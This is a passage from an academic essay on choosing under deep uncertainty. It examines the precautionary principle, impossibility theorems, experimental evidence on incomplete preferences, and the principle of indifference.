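Now suppose she judges that a release is more likely if the shells go by rail, because the incinerators are equally dangerous and the journey adds another chance of an accident. Every probability function that fits her judgement then gives the rail plan the higher chance of disaster. She can therefore conclude that she should burn the shells at the depot without assigning a numerical probability to either plan.

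Suppose instead that the distant site already has an identical incinerator, so going by rail saves $200 million. The worst outcome of the rail plan is then a release with $200 million saved, which is slightly less bad than a release with the money spent. Maximin therefore requires her to send the shells by rail, although she knows that this is more dangerous. Knowing which plan is more dangerous isn't enough to choose between them either, because the saving might be worth an extra risk of one in a billion but not one in a hundred.

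She could avoid the question of how much more dangerous the journey is by treating catastrophe as so bad that no ordinary benefit could outweigh it. She would then always choose the plan that makes catastrophe least likely, and consider money only to break ties. Such a rule is called lexical because it ranks considerations in strict order, as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter and then by their second. A lexical rule needs only comparisons, and if these are transitive, so is its ranking of options that differ in their risk of catastrophe. But she would have to give up any benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe. And if she couldn't compare how likely catastrophe is under each plan, she couldn't treat the plans as tied either, so she couldn't use the rule to choose.

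Stefánsson thinks the view that we should never accept any chance of catastrophe in exchange for a chance of ordinary goods is too implausible to deserve serious discussion. Most defenders of precaution don't hold it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defended the precautionary principle in a 2014 book, notes that its defenders often dismiss such absolutist readings as unfair distortions. But to avoid absolutism, defenders apparently have to ignore either small differences in catastrophic risk or risks below some threshold, and Stefánsson's theorems show that each option creates problems.

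### Overlooking small differences

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) used two impossibility theorems to argue that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. Under his version, we must prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal if the difference in likelihood is large enough. Stefánsson combines this rule with two other conditions.

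One is transitivity of preference, meaning that if Y is at least as good as X, and Z is at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X. The other is a weak trade-off condition he calls Weak Archimedes. It requires that we can make up for at least some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe by making a good ordinary outcome more likely relative to a worse one. One of his examples is research on artificial intelligence, which most people endorse even if they know it may lead to catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

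No decision rule can satisfy all three. To see why, suppose a difference in risk matters once it reaches one percentage point.

1. Start with a policy that carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe.
2. By the trade-off condition, some policy with a slightly higher risk, say 2.3 per cent, has enough extra benefits to be at least as good.
3. Repeat the step to reach policies with risks of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.2 per cent, each at least as good as the one before.
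4. By transitivity, the policy with a 3.2 per cent risk is at least as good as the one with a 2 per cent risk.
5. But their risks differ by 1.2 points, so by the precautionary rule the 2 per cent policy must be strictly better. This is a contradiction.

In the actual proof, Stefánsson represents each option as a list of possible outcomes instead of using percentages. He makes a catastrophe more likely by listing it more often, so that it can happen in more ways. He also has to ensure that the steps add up, because a risk that rose by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on would never rise by a full point. He therefore assumes that listing the catastrophe often enough will always make it sufficiently more likely, unless it was already almost certain. Each step adds at least one listing, so a finite number of steps is enough.

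The trade-off condition is stronger than it first sounds, because the proof needs it to hold at every step. Someone might accept a slightly higher risk when the risk is 2 per cent but refuse any increase at 3 per cent. She would avoid the contradiction, but only by setting a threshold, which leads to Stefánsson's other theorem.

A defender of the rule who gave up transitivity would move willingly from each policy to the next, then pay to go back to the first. Someone could take all her money by repeating the cycle. Stefánsson adds that allowing gaps in her preferences won't help, because the rule violates even a weaker condition that forbids only such cycles.

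Stefánsson's theorem improves on Peterson's by assuming less. It drops Peterson's dominance condition, which compares options state by state. It also requires only that ordinary benefits could at least make up for an increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, whereas Peterson required that they could *precisely* balance it.

This second change answers an objection from Steel. Suppose we can sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and can say only that there is strong, some or minimal evidence for an outcome, or that it is merely possible. Steel asks what increase in the credibility of catastrophe would precisely offset a given increase in the credibility of an excellent outcome. He seems right that any answer would be arbitrary without numbers. But we don't need a precise balance to judge that some large benefit outweighs some small increase in risk.

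In *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) raised three objections to Peterson. One is that catastrophes and ordinary goods may be incommensurable, so that no amount of one is exactly as good as any amount of the other. Stefánsson replies that we can still rank some combinations of incommensurable goods. For example, on scales from 1 to 10, a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom, even if no two mixtures of pleasure and freedom are exactly equally good.

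Boyer-Kassem seems to make the stronger claim that no ordinary benefit could compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe. This is the lexical view again, and someone who holds it can consistently reject the trade-off condition. He also doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to incommensurable outcomes, because that would require dropping the assumption that every pair of options can be ranked. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart has since dropped that assumption, weakened the trade-off condition and found that impossibilities remain.

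Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Stefánsson concedes that the rule is too simple for acts with several possible fatal outcomes. He treats it as what the full principle implies when each act has only one, so if the rule is false in those cases, the full principle is false too.

Finally, Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, because people may be unable to make meaningful judgements of likelihood or may be unaware of some outcomes. Stefánsson accepts that his results have little bearing on choices where nobody can compare likelihoods. But he points out that defenders such as Steel want the principle to apply when people can compare them, and even in some cases where the probabilities are known.

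### Ignoring risks below a threshold

Now suppose that only a risk above some fixed threshold counts. If one act carries a risk of catastrophe above the threshold and another doesn't, and the catastrophes are equally bad, we should choose the second act. This rule is compatible with transitivity. It conflicts directly with the trade-off condition when a risk is exactly at the threshold, because no benefit can then justify increasing it at all. Stefánsson therefore exempts that case from the condition.

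The trouble comes from a principle he calls Sub-alternative Dominance. Suppose we can divide two options into matching parts, and choosing an option means getting all of its parts. If each part of one option is at least as good as the matching part of the other, then the first option should be at least as good overall. For example, if you would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, you should prefer living in Boston all year.

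The principle fails when the parts affect one another. For example, you might enjoy a few drinks on any given evening and still not want to drink every evening. Stefánsson therefore restricts the principle to cases where combining the parts doesn't change how likely or desirable their outcomes are relative to one another.

The threshold rule violates it even with this restriction. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and a regulator is considering two new farm chemicals. Each has a 0.7 per cent chance of causing an ecological catastrophe and would replace an older product with a 0.4 per cent chance, but its larger harvests make up for the added risk. Each replacement is at least as good as the older product on its own, so replacing both should be at least as good as replacing neither. But if the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.8 per cent with the two old products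 and about 1.4 per cent with the two new ones. Replacing both crosses the threshold, so the rule requires her to prefer replacing neither.

Stefánsson admits that this isn't an inconsistency in most senses of the word. He objects that, in practice, the regulator can't judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it, but must consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval. She could avoid the conflict by moving the threshold from case to case, but he doubts that such a rule could give useful guidance. This practical problem seems less damaging than a violation of transitivity, because someone who cares about the total risk might reasonably expect that she can't assess each contribution on its own. The rule that overlooks small differences has the same problem and also violates transitivity.

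### Why the theorems don't reach complete ignorance

Both proofs assume that a catastrophe becomes more likely when there are more ways for it to happen. This assumption fails under complete ignorance, because Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions let someone merge the extra ways into one without changing anything. A defender of the precautionary principle could therefore avoid the theorems by applying it only under complete ignorance. But if complete ignorance almost never occurs, the principle would almost never apply.

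Even if complete ignorance were common, limiting the principle to such cases wouldn't do much to defend it. As the nerve-gas example shows, a completely ignorant official can't use differences in likelihood to choose between two plans that could both end in catastrophe. The principle would help her only when some option avoids the catastrophe or at least has a less terrible worst case.

But the theorems also don't apply to many people who aren't completely ignorant. A person can satisfy the minimal claim and still be unable to use Peterson's rule. She may also be unable to compare the likelihood of catastrophe with the threshold, in which case she can't use the threshold rule either. To remove the refuge, Stefánsson would need a claim closer to the decision-relevant one.

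### How little comparisons can decide

Even a person who can compare every pair of likelihoods may not know what to choose. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, studied people who can rank events by likelihood and outcomes by desirability, but have no common scale for the two. The natural rule is to prefer one act to another if it is more likely to turn out better than to turn out worse. They show that this rule can lead in a circle, using three acts and six states:

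| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Act f | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Act g | 0 | −15 | 100 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act h | −25 | 0 | −40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Act f does better than g in states 1, 2 and 4, which have a combined probability of 5/9. Likewise, g has a 5/9 chance of doing better than h, and h has a 5/9 chance of doing better than f. The rule ignores how much better each act does. If we treat the figures as amounts of utility, h has a negative average and f a positive one, but h still beats f under the rule.

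Dubois and colleagues can avoid these circles by using a different ordering of likelihood, under which an event is only as plausible as the most plausible state in it. But the rule then tends either to leave most choices undecided or to encourage very risky ones. In their example, taken from Savage, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. He can break a sixth straight into the bowl, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. Under this rule, he must break it straight into the bowl if he thinks it is more likely to be fresh than rotten, and throw it away if he thinks it is more likely to be rotten. If he thinks neither is more likely, all three acts are equally good. The rule never gives him a reason to prefer the cup, although using it takes little effort and could save the omelette.

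This rule would be disastrous for catastrophic risks because most catastrophes are less likely to happen than not, so someone using it would refuse even a cheap precaution that is worth its cost only if the catastrophe happens. Dubois and colleagues prefer a more pessimistic rule, under which the cook uses the cup when he is fairly ignorant about the egg. But to apply that rule, he must measure likelihood and desirability on a common scale, and ranking each separately doesn't provide one. Dubois and colleagues leave open whether any rule could be both reasonably cautious and decisive without such a scale or numbers.

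## Do people's choices show that they always have likelihood judgements?

If people can always compare likelihoods, nobody needs a rule for choosing under complete ignorance. Many economists have thought that people's choices prove that they can. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take any two things that might happen, A and B. Somebody could offer you a prize if A happens, or the same prize if B happens.
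2. You have to take one of the two offers.
3. Since all you want is the prize, you will take the offer you think is more likely to pay. If you don't mind which you get, you think A and B are equally likely.
4. So you can compare the likelihoods of any two possibilities.

If this works, it establishes the completeness claim, and the weaker claims along with it.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly someone believes something by how she would bet on it. De Finetti independently developed a similar account. In 1954 Savage built a full theory on preferences between bets and proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms chooses as though she had a single probability function. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He wrote in 1976, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities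 to every conceivable event."

Savage's theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because one of its axioms is that people can rank any two options, which is what the first two steps are supposed to make plausible. Friedman's "as if" is also a weaker claim than it might appear. He had said much the same about expert billiards players, who shoot as if they knew the mathematics of the balls' paths, and he didn't think that they did the calculations. Treating people as if they always had likelihood judgements may predict their behaviour well even if they have no opinion about many of the events.

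We can also use the argument to get numbers. Let A be that a certain dam fails within ten years, and let B be that you draw a marked ball from an urn of 100. Suppose you would rather bet on A when two balls are marked, and on B when ten are. By step 3, you think the probability that the dam fails is between 2 and 10 per cent. We can narrow the range by changing the number of marked balls until you switch, and use a larger urn for rarer dangers. If the argument is right, everybody has a single switching point for every danger.

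### Bets that nobody can collect

The first step requires the prize to be worth the same to you whichever way you win it. With catastrophes, it often isn't. If you bet on human extinction and win, you won't be alive to collect. If you bet $1,000 on a nuclear war, the money may be worthless afterwards, so you would rather bet on almost any urn, however likely you thought the war was. A bet on a flood can have the opposite problem. You might need the money much more if your house had just been washed away, so you might bet on the flood as insurance even if you thought it was less likely than the draw.

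Ramsey began with propositions whose truth matters to a person only because of the bet, but a catastrophe such as a war never matters only for that reason. We could ask you to imagine a prize that would be just as valuable after the war, but then you would only be telling us what you would choose, and we wouldn't be observing an actual choice. You would probably work out the answer by asking yourself how likely the war is, and imagining the prize wouldn't give you an opinion about that if you had none.

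### Choosing without an opinion

Even when people can collect on a bet, a choice may be only a guess. In 1983 the political theorist Jon Elster pointed out that one could certainly get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

An observer could work out probabilities that would make sense of a dog's choices, such as whether to run from a lorry or investigate a strange noise. Or suppose an urn holds 250 balls, each blue or green, and you don't know how many there are of each. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. If you agree to draw, an observer may infer that you think blue is at least as likely as green, but your agreement is not evidence about what is in the urn.

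These examples are good replies to someone who thinks that Knightian uncertainty disappears as soon as people choose. They are less effective against Savage, who was interested in people's opinions and didn't claim that those opinions were well founded. He could accept that the political scientist's figure is worthless and still say that she has one. An effective reply to him would need an example of someone who chooses without having an opinion at all.

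A completely ignorant person who follows Hurwicz's rule can choose as if she had a precise likelihood judgement. Suppose she gives the best outcome of each option a weight of 0.4 and the worst a weight of 0.6. She then values a bet on the dam failing as much as a 40 per cent chance of the prize. She prefers it to a bet on drawing a marked ball from an urn with 35 marked balls out of 100, but rejects it if 45 are marked. An observer who saw only these choices would conclude that she thinks the dam has about a 40 per cent chance of failing. But she would make the same choices if we offered her a bet on the dam *holding*. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, and hers would add up to 80, so her choices don't reflect a precise judgement of how likely the dam is to fail.

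### Ellsberg's urn

Hurwicz's rule may seem artificial, but many ordinary people make choices with the same problem. Take Ellsberg's urn again, with its 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball, and you make two choices between bets with the same prize:

- a bet on red, or a bet on black;
- a bet on "red or yellow", or a bet on "black or yellow".

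People commonly choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. These are the bets with known chances, one third and two thirds.

By step 3, the first choice shows that you think red is more likely than black, and the second shows that you think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow". But no ball is both yellow and another colour, so by additivity, adding yellow to both sides of the first comparison can't reverse it. The two comparisons contradict each other. We can also see this from the probabilities. The first choice requires black to have a probability below one third. The second requires

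2/3 > 1/3 + P(yellow),

so yellow must also be below one third. But black and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls.

It isn't very plausible to defend the betting argument by saying that people who choose this way compare the likelihoods incoherently. If we swap the words "black" and "yellow" in the bets, the same people will presumably still choose the bets with known chances. If they were comparing likelihoods, they would have to believe that red is more likely than black and also more likely than yellow, though they know that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

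A simpler explanation is that they are cautious and rank the bets by their lowest probabilities of winning, as in Alon and Lehrer's example. The lowest probability is one third for red and zero for black, and two thirds for "black or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow", so this rule leads to both of the common choices. Someone who follows it can rank any two bets, as Savage assumes people can, without having an opinion on whether red is more likely than black. Step 3 can therefore fail even if people never hesitate over a choice.

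Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested how often people's choices fit a single probability function. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at prices that changed each time. Only one asset would pay out. One had a known one-third chance of paying out, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two thirds. A person who buys more of the known asset than of the cheaper unknown one, whichever that is, is doing what Ellsberg described.

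Hardly anyone was perfectly consistent with any theory, so Dembo and colleagues scored how close each person came. A score of 0.9 means that inconsistent choices wasted up to 10 per cent of the budget. Only 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68.2 per cent for a theory that let people shift probability between the two unknown assets from one choice to the next. Dembo and colleagues also compared a simple model of attitudes to unknown chances with one in which people use a single probability function but needn't maximise expected utility. The first fitted 42.9 per cent of people better and the second 44.8 per cent.

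The people in this experiment chose about as consistently as 168 others who knew all three chances. So people can choose fairly consistently without choosing as if they had a single probability for each event. The half whose choices did fit a single function may have judged the two assets with unknown chances equally likely to pay out, or treated them alike because they had no reason to favour either.

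### Letting people decline to choose

Step 2 makes gaps hard to see, because anyone with no opinion has to choose anyway. Several experimenters have therefore offered a way out.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked students to make 21 choices between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Students didn't know the mixture in one urn but knew the mixture in the other, which changed by five balls at a time from all red to all black. A ball of the student's chosen colour won €15. For each choice, students could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device choose the urn.

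Someone with a single probability for her colour should use the device at most once, in the row where the known urn offers exactly that chance. But if her probabilities range from 33 to 47 per cent, she may use it at 35, 40 and 45 per cent, since she can't rank the urns in those rows. Cettolin and Riedl dropped 20 of their 55 students for choosing an obviously worse option in the first or last row. Of the rest, 48 per cent used the device at least twice, most of them in consecutive rows.

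They then checked whether carelessness or small differences could explain this. When they replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50 for a new group, only 10 per cent used the device more than once. For another group, they raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. These students used the device mostly in rows where the known urn offered a better chance, as they should if they had a range of probabilities in mind.

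But some people who can rank everything may still like the device, because mixing the two urns reduces their exposure to the unknown one. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to separate this motive from incompleteness. They measured what people would pay to randomise, assuming that those who want to mix will pay for it and those who can't rank the options won't. They found that about half of their subjects behaved consistently with a model of incomplete preferences.

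*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that tries to separate ties, hedging and gaps without relying on what people will pay. Subjects looked at two shapes and could win money by betting on the larger one. For each shape, they stated what chance of winning a lottery would be as good as a bet on that shape, giving either a single figure or a range. If the lottery's chance fell within the range, a coin toss decided whether they got the lottery or the bet. They could also divide their chances between the two shapes as they liked.

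A range can reveal a gap. Suppose someone states a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes, and consider a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of winning.

- She has asked for a coin toss between this lottery and a bet on the left shape. If she can rank everything, the coin toss must be at least as good for her as the lottery.
- The same is true of a coin toss between the lottery and a bet on the right shape.
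- Someone who likes hedging, or doesn't mind it, should then find an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good as the lottery.
- But this mixture gives her the lottery half the time and a bet on a randomly chosen shape the other half. Such a bet wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance is 27 + 25 = 52 per cent, which is worse than 54.

So a taste for hedging can't explain her answers. If she couldn't rank the bets against the lottery, there is no contradiction, because asking for the coin toss didn't mean she thought it was at least as good.

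The 218 subjects each went through 12 rounds. In 53 per cent of rounds, they chose as if they had a single probability. In 41 per cent, they gave at least one range, and in 43 per cent of those, or about one sixth of all rounds, no complete ranking that allows for hedging could explain their choices. Of the rounds in which subjects split their bet between the shapes, Halevy and colleagues could attribute 32 per cent to a tie and 38 per cent to hedging. They estimate that incompleteness accounts for at least the remaining 30 per cent, since it may also have caused some of the choices that hedging could explain.

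One comparison shows how much ties and gaps can differ. Subjects saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and picked the larger shape about equally often (58 and 55 per cent of the time). With the squares, half of them reported a tie by giving 50 per cent for both bets, and 32 per cent gave a range. With the rectangles, which differ in both height and width, only 18 per cent reported a tie and 54 per cent gave a range. An observer who saw only how often people bet correctly could not have told these cases apart.

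Other experiments let people put a decision off. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects faced 75 choices between lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now". If a choice they had put off was selected for payment, they had to make it then and lost half a euro or half a pound. An indifferent person has no reason to pay this, because she could pick at random. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design in which people can report indifference between all the options and receive one at random for free, so they have no reason to hide their indifference. Halevy and colleagues object that people may also put off a choice because they hope to learn more or expect to change their minds.

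People can lack a preference between two options even if they have a judgement about how likely the outcomes are. Someone may be unable to choose between two insurance policies because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, or because she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to bear. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to find out which matters more. More than 1,300 people ranked gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and could say that they didn't know which gamble they preferred. In the main sample, 39 per cent did so at least once, but in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Gaps in preference were reported by 43 per cent of those who said they were unsure of the probability and 36 per cent of those who said they were sure of it. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact odds, the proportion who reported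 a gap was no lower than in the main sample. They conclude that most of the gaps came from uncertain tastes.

*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) gives a theory of how this could happen. In it, a person has a probability for every event and can value any simple bet, but she can't value options with too many different outcomes. She could bet on each illness separately and still be unable to rank two complicated policies. Hesitation therefore isn't always evidence of ignorance about likelihoods. The experiment with the shapes avoids most of this problem, since everyone wanted the same prize and only the likelihood of winning it was in doubt.

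Nielsen and Rigotti also made people choose between the same gambles without the option of saying they didn't know. About 95 per cent of subjects then reversed at least one clear preference they had stated when they were free to decline. The gambles that produced the most reversals were those on which other subjects most often said they didn't know. Halevy and colleagues note that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme didn't strictly reward honest answers, but the pattern suggests at least some forced choices are arbitrary.

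These experiments are evidence against the completeness claim, but they don't show that anyone was completely ignorant. The ranges that subjects gave for the shapes were about 27 percentage points wide on average, so subjects could still rank the bets against most lotteries. Their answers were also more coherent than Hurwicz's rule would lead us to expect. If someone thinks the left shape has a 40 to 70 per cent chance of being larger, she should give the right shape 30 to 60 per cent, and the four figures average 50. In about half of the rounds with a range, the average was between 49 and 51. This supports something like the minimal claim for people who can see the shapes they are betting on, but it is much weaker evidence about somebody facing an unprecedented catastrophe.

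### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

A defender of completeness can concede all this and argue that the gaps are failures of rationality. The usual argument is that people with gaps can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they had to be. Suppose a government cares only about how likely its flood defences are to fail, and can't say whether a levee or a dam would be more likely to fail. It replaces a well-built dam with a levee, and later replaces the levee with a dam slightly worse than the first. If it couldn't rank the levee against either dam, neither decision went against its preferences, but it has ended up with a worse dam than it started with. A government with a complete and transitive ranking would have refused one of the exchanges, because it would have to rank the levee below the first dam or above the second.

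In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga made a similar argument with two bets. In one version, someone thinks that the probability of a severe pandemic within 20 years is between 10 and 80 per cent. The first bet pays her $150 if there is a pandemic and costs her $100 if there isn't. The second, which she hears about a moment later, pays $150 if there is no pandemic and costs $100 if there is one. If the probability of a pandemic is p, the bets have expected values of

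250p − 100 and 150 − 250p.

The first bet is worth taking if p is above 40 per cent, and the second if it is below 60 per cent. Her range includes values above and below each figure, so she can't rank either bet against doing nothing, and she might turn down both. But the two bets together would have earned her $50 whatever happened, and anyone with a single probability would have accepted at least one of them.

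You can avoid these losses without ranking every option. If you can't rank two options, you may choose either, but you can still take your earlier choices into account. The government can refuse to replace the levee with anything worse than the dam it gave up, and the bettor can decide to accept the second bet if she turns down the first. A critic may find it odd that the right choice now depends on an earlier one that revealed nothing about levees or pandemics. That seems a minor drawback compared with pretending to know which is more likely, and people who carry out plans let earlier choices guide later ones all the time.

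Some rational choice theorists do not accept completeness even as an ideal. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". If we drop it, we can still require people to be coherent. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) gives axioms for preferences with gaps and shows how sets of probabilities and utilities can represent them. When only the probabilities are imprecise, each probability function in the set ranks every pair of events without contradicting any comparison the person has made. This suggests a weaker requirement, which Joyce and others have defended: a rational person's comparisons can have gaps, but it must be possible to fill them coherently.

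Someone who meets this requirement can avoid the losses by choosing one of the functions and acting on it from then on. But this doesn't mean that she had the missing judgements all along. Suppose an official thinks the probability of a dam failure is between 1 and 20 per cent. She could adopt a figure of 3 per cent, while a colleague with the same evidence adopted 15. Both would then choose consistently without having learned anything about the dam. Even if rationality required them to settle on a figure, that would show only that they ought to have an opinion, not that they already have one or that the evidence favours either figure.

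The betting argument therefore shows at most that people can always act on a comparison of likelihoods if they have to. It doesn't show that they have made the corresponding judgement, or that their evidence would justify it. Stefánsson defines complete ignorance in terms of judgements, so an official who is made to bet on one of two disasters, but sincerely declines to say how their likelihoods compare, doesn't stop being completely ignorant by placing the bet.

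## Can a lack of evidence itself justify a comparison?

There is a much shorter argument for the completeness claim than the one from betting. If your evidence favours one of any two possibilities, you should judge that one more likely. If it favours neither, you should judge them equally likely. Either way you have compared them, so nobody who reasons properly is ever completely ignorant.

The second half of this argument relies on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability if you have no reason to discriminate between them. Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace used the principle long before Keynes named it in 1921. Under the Laplace rule, you assign equal probabilities to all the states for which you have no probabilities, then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

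*Indifference to anti-Humean chances* (Gallow 2023) separates a weak version of the principle of indifference from a strong one. Under the weak version, which Keynes and Roger White defend, you should be equally confident of two propositions if your evidence bears on them symmetrically. The strong version, which Richard Pettigrew defends, adds that when you have no evidence, every possibility you recognise is symmetrical with every other.

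Only the strong version lets a lack of evidence justify a comparison. The usual example of a die doesn't support it, because we know that the sides of a die are alike. The official with two identical reactors also has a reason to judge a meltdown equally likely at each. It is harder to see what reason she would have for judging a catastrophe as likely as not if she knew only that some new technology might or might not cause one. That judgment would also commit her to a strong opinion for which she has no evidence, that a catastrophe is more likely than drawing a marked ball from an urn in which 49 of the 100 balls are marked.

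### Deriving the principle from axioms of choice

In *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, the economist Sinn (1980) tried to show that the principle follows from two axioms of expected utility theory. One is that people can rank their options completely and transitively. The other, independence, implies that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't change how good the lottery is.

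Suppose an unfamiliar machine will show a circle, a square or a triangle, and you have no idea which is more likely. Sinn's derivation then goes like this:

1. Ticket 1 pays $30 for a circle, $20 for a square and $10 for a triangle. Rotate the prizes to get ticket 2, which pays $10, $30 and $20, and ticket 3, which pays $20, $10 and $30. If you denied that one ticket was at least as good as another, Sinn argues, you would be treating some symbol as more likely than another. So the tickets are equally good.
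2. Now consider a fair draw that gives you one of the three tickets. By independence, the draw is exactly as good as ticket 1.
3. Whichever symbol the machine shows, the draw gives you equal chances of $30, $20 and $10. So ticket 1 is as good as a lottery with known chances of one third for each prize.

The same reasoning works for any prizes and any number of states. If there are n states, you have to choose as if each had a probability of 1/n.

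Sinn says that independence plays the crucial role, and it does against someone who uses maximin. She agrees that the three tickets are equally good, since each guarantees only $10. But she may prefer the draw, because it replaces unknown chances with known ones. Sinn's answer uses an argument by Howard Raiffa about an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. People typically pay less to bet on a colour from this urn than from one they know to be half black and half white. Raiffa lets a coin decide which colour they bet on. If the proportion of black balls is p, their chance of winning is then

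½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever the mix. Yet people typically say that they would pay no more for this version than for the original bet, so their answers are inconsistent. Someone who consistently likes hedging would pay more for the coin toss, and she could reject independence without contradicting herself.

Sinn notes that his argument doesn't need people to rank every pair of options, only to be indifferent between the tickets and to have transitive preferences. But someone with gaps in her judgements denies that she is indifferent, and the argument against her depends entirely on that first step. She can decline to rank the tickets without thinking that any symbol is more likely.

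Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, thinks a gap in preferences would be irrational here. If two options differ only because two outcomes have traded places, and neither state is more probable than the other, he argues, every advantage of one option is matched by an equivalent advantage of the other. But the advantages are equivalent only if the two states deserve equal weight, and a completely ignorant decision-maker has no view about that. Sinn has shown how to get numbers from ties, but not that ignorance produces ties.

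Others defend the principle of indifference as a form of caution. If you are 90 per cent confident of a catastrophe and it doesn't happen, you were badly wrong, while at 50 per cent you can never be that far from the truth. *Justifying the Principle of Indifference* (Williamson, 2018) argues along these lines that equal probabilities minimise the worst possible inaccuracy. This is a reason to choose a cautious figure if you need one, but it isn't evidence that the possibilities are equally likely. It also doesn't settle which possibilities should get equal probabilities.

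### Dividing the possibilities differently

Suppose you have no evidence about whether there will be a catastrophe. If you divide the possibilities into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the principle of indifference gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2. If you divide them into "catastrophe by war", "catastrophe by disease" and "no catastrophe", each gets 1/3, so the probability of catastrophe is 2/3. With nine causes on the list it would be 9/10, even though you had learned nothing new. This is called the partition problem, because the answer depends on how you partition, or divide up, the possibilities. Experimenters have found that people's estimates also shift with how the options are listed.

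Using only the finest division doesn't always solve this problem, because some quantities have no finest division. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* describes Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides up to two feet long. If we treat equal ranges of length as equally likely, the probability that a cube's sides are under one foot long is 1/2. If we instead treat equal ranges of face area as equally likely, up to four square feet, the probability that its faces are under one square foot is 1/4, even though both descriptions pick out the same cubes.

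Another reply is that one way of describing the possibilities may be more natural than the rest. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, uses Richard von Mises's puzzle about wine and water to show that this won't always help. A glass holds a mixture of the two, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our probability evenly over that ratio, the chance that the glass contains more water than wine is 2/3. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread our probability evenly over that ratio instead, the chance is 1/3. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid is divided by the other, so neither is more natural.

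Sinn thinks the problem matters less for a theory of subjective probability. His example is the mathematician d'Alembert, who divided two tosses of a coin into three cases: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice. Sinn says d'Alembert should have given each case a probability of 1/3 if he really saw no reason to think one more likely than another. If he had drawn a tree with a fork for each toss, he would have seen that the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

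A probability tree helps with coins because we know that each toss is a separate event with two similar outcomes. We don't know how to draw such a tree for catastrophes. Suppose the two branches at each fork are equally likely. If the first fork separates catastrophe from no catastrophe, and the second divides catastrophe into war and disease, the probability of catastrophe is 1/2. If the first fork separates catastrophe by war from everything else, and the second separates catastrophe by disease from no catastrophe, the probability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

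Sinn also has an answer for people who don't know which division is right. Savage imagined drawing two balls from an urn known to contain two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. The probability of one of each is 1/3 if we count three states, and 1/2 if we count "black, white" and "white, black" separately. Sinn gives the two divisions equal weight and gets 5/12. Doing the same with our first two lists of catastrophes gives 7/12. But if somebody suggests a third list that adds catastrophe by climate change, the average rises to 23/36, so the result depends on which lists people happen to think of.

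Someone who accepts only the weak version of the principle can avoid these contradictions by applying it only when she has evidence that the possibilities are symmetrical. According to Norton, we can properly assign equal probabilities only if we know enough to identify the right division, in which case our ignorance isn't complete. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, calls getting beyond uncertainty "a cognitive achievement" and objects that traditional indifference principles trivialise it.

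### The same ignorance about everything

Norton keeps the principle of indifference. He thinks the contradictions come from assuming that degrees of belief must be probabilities. If we drop that assumption, he argues, the principle leads to a single state of complete ignorance.

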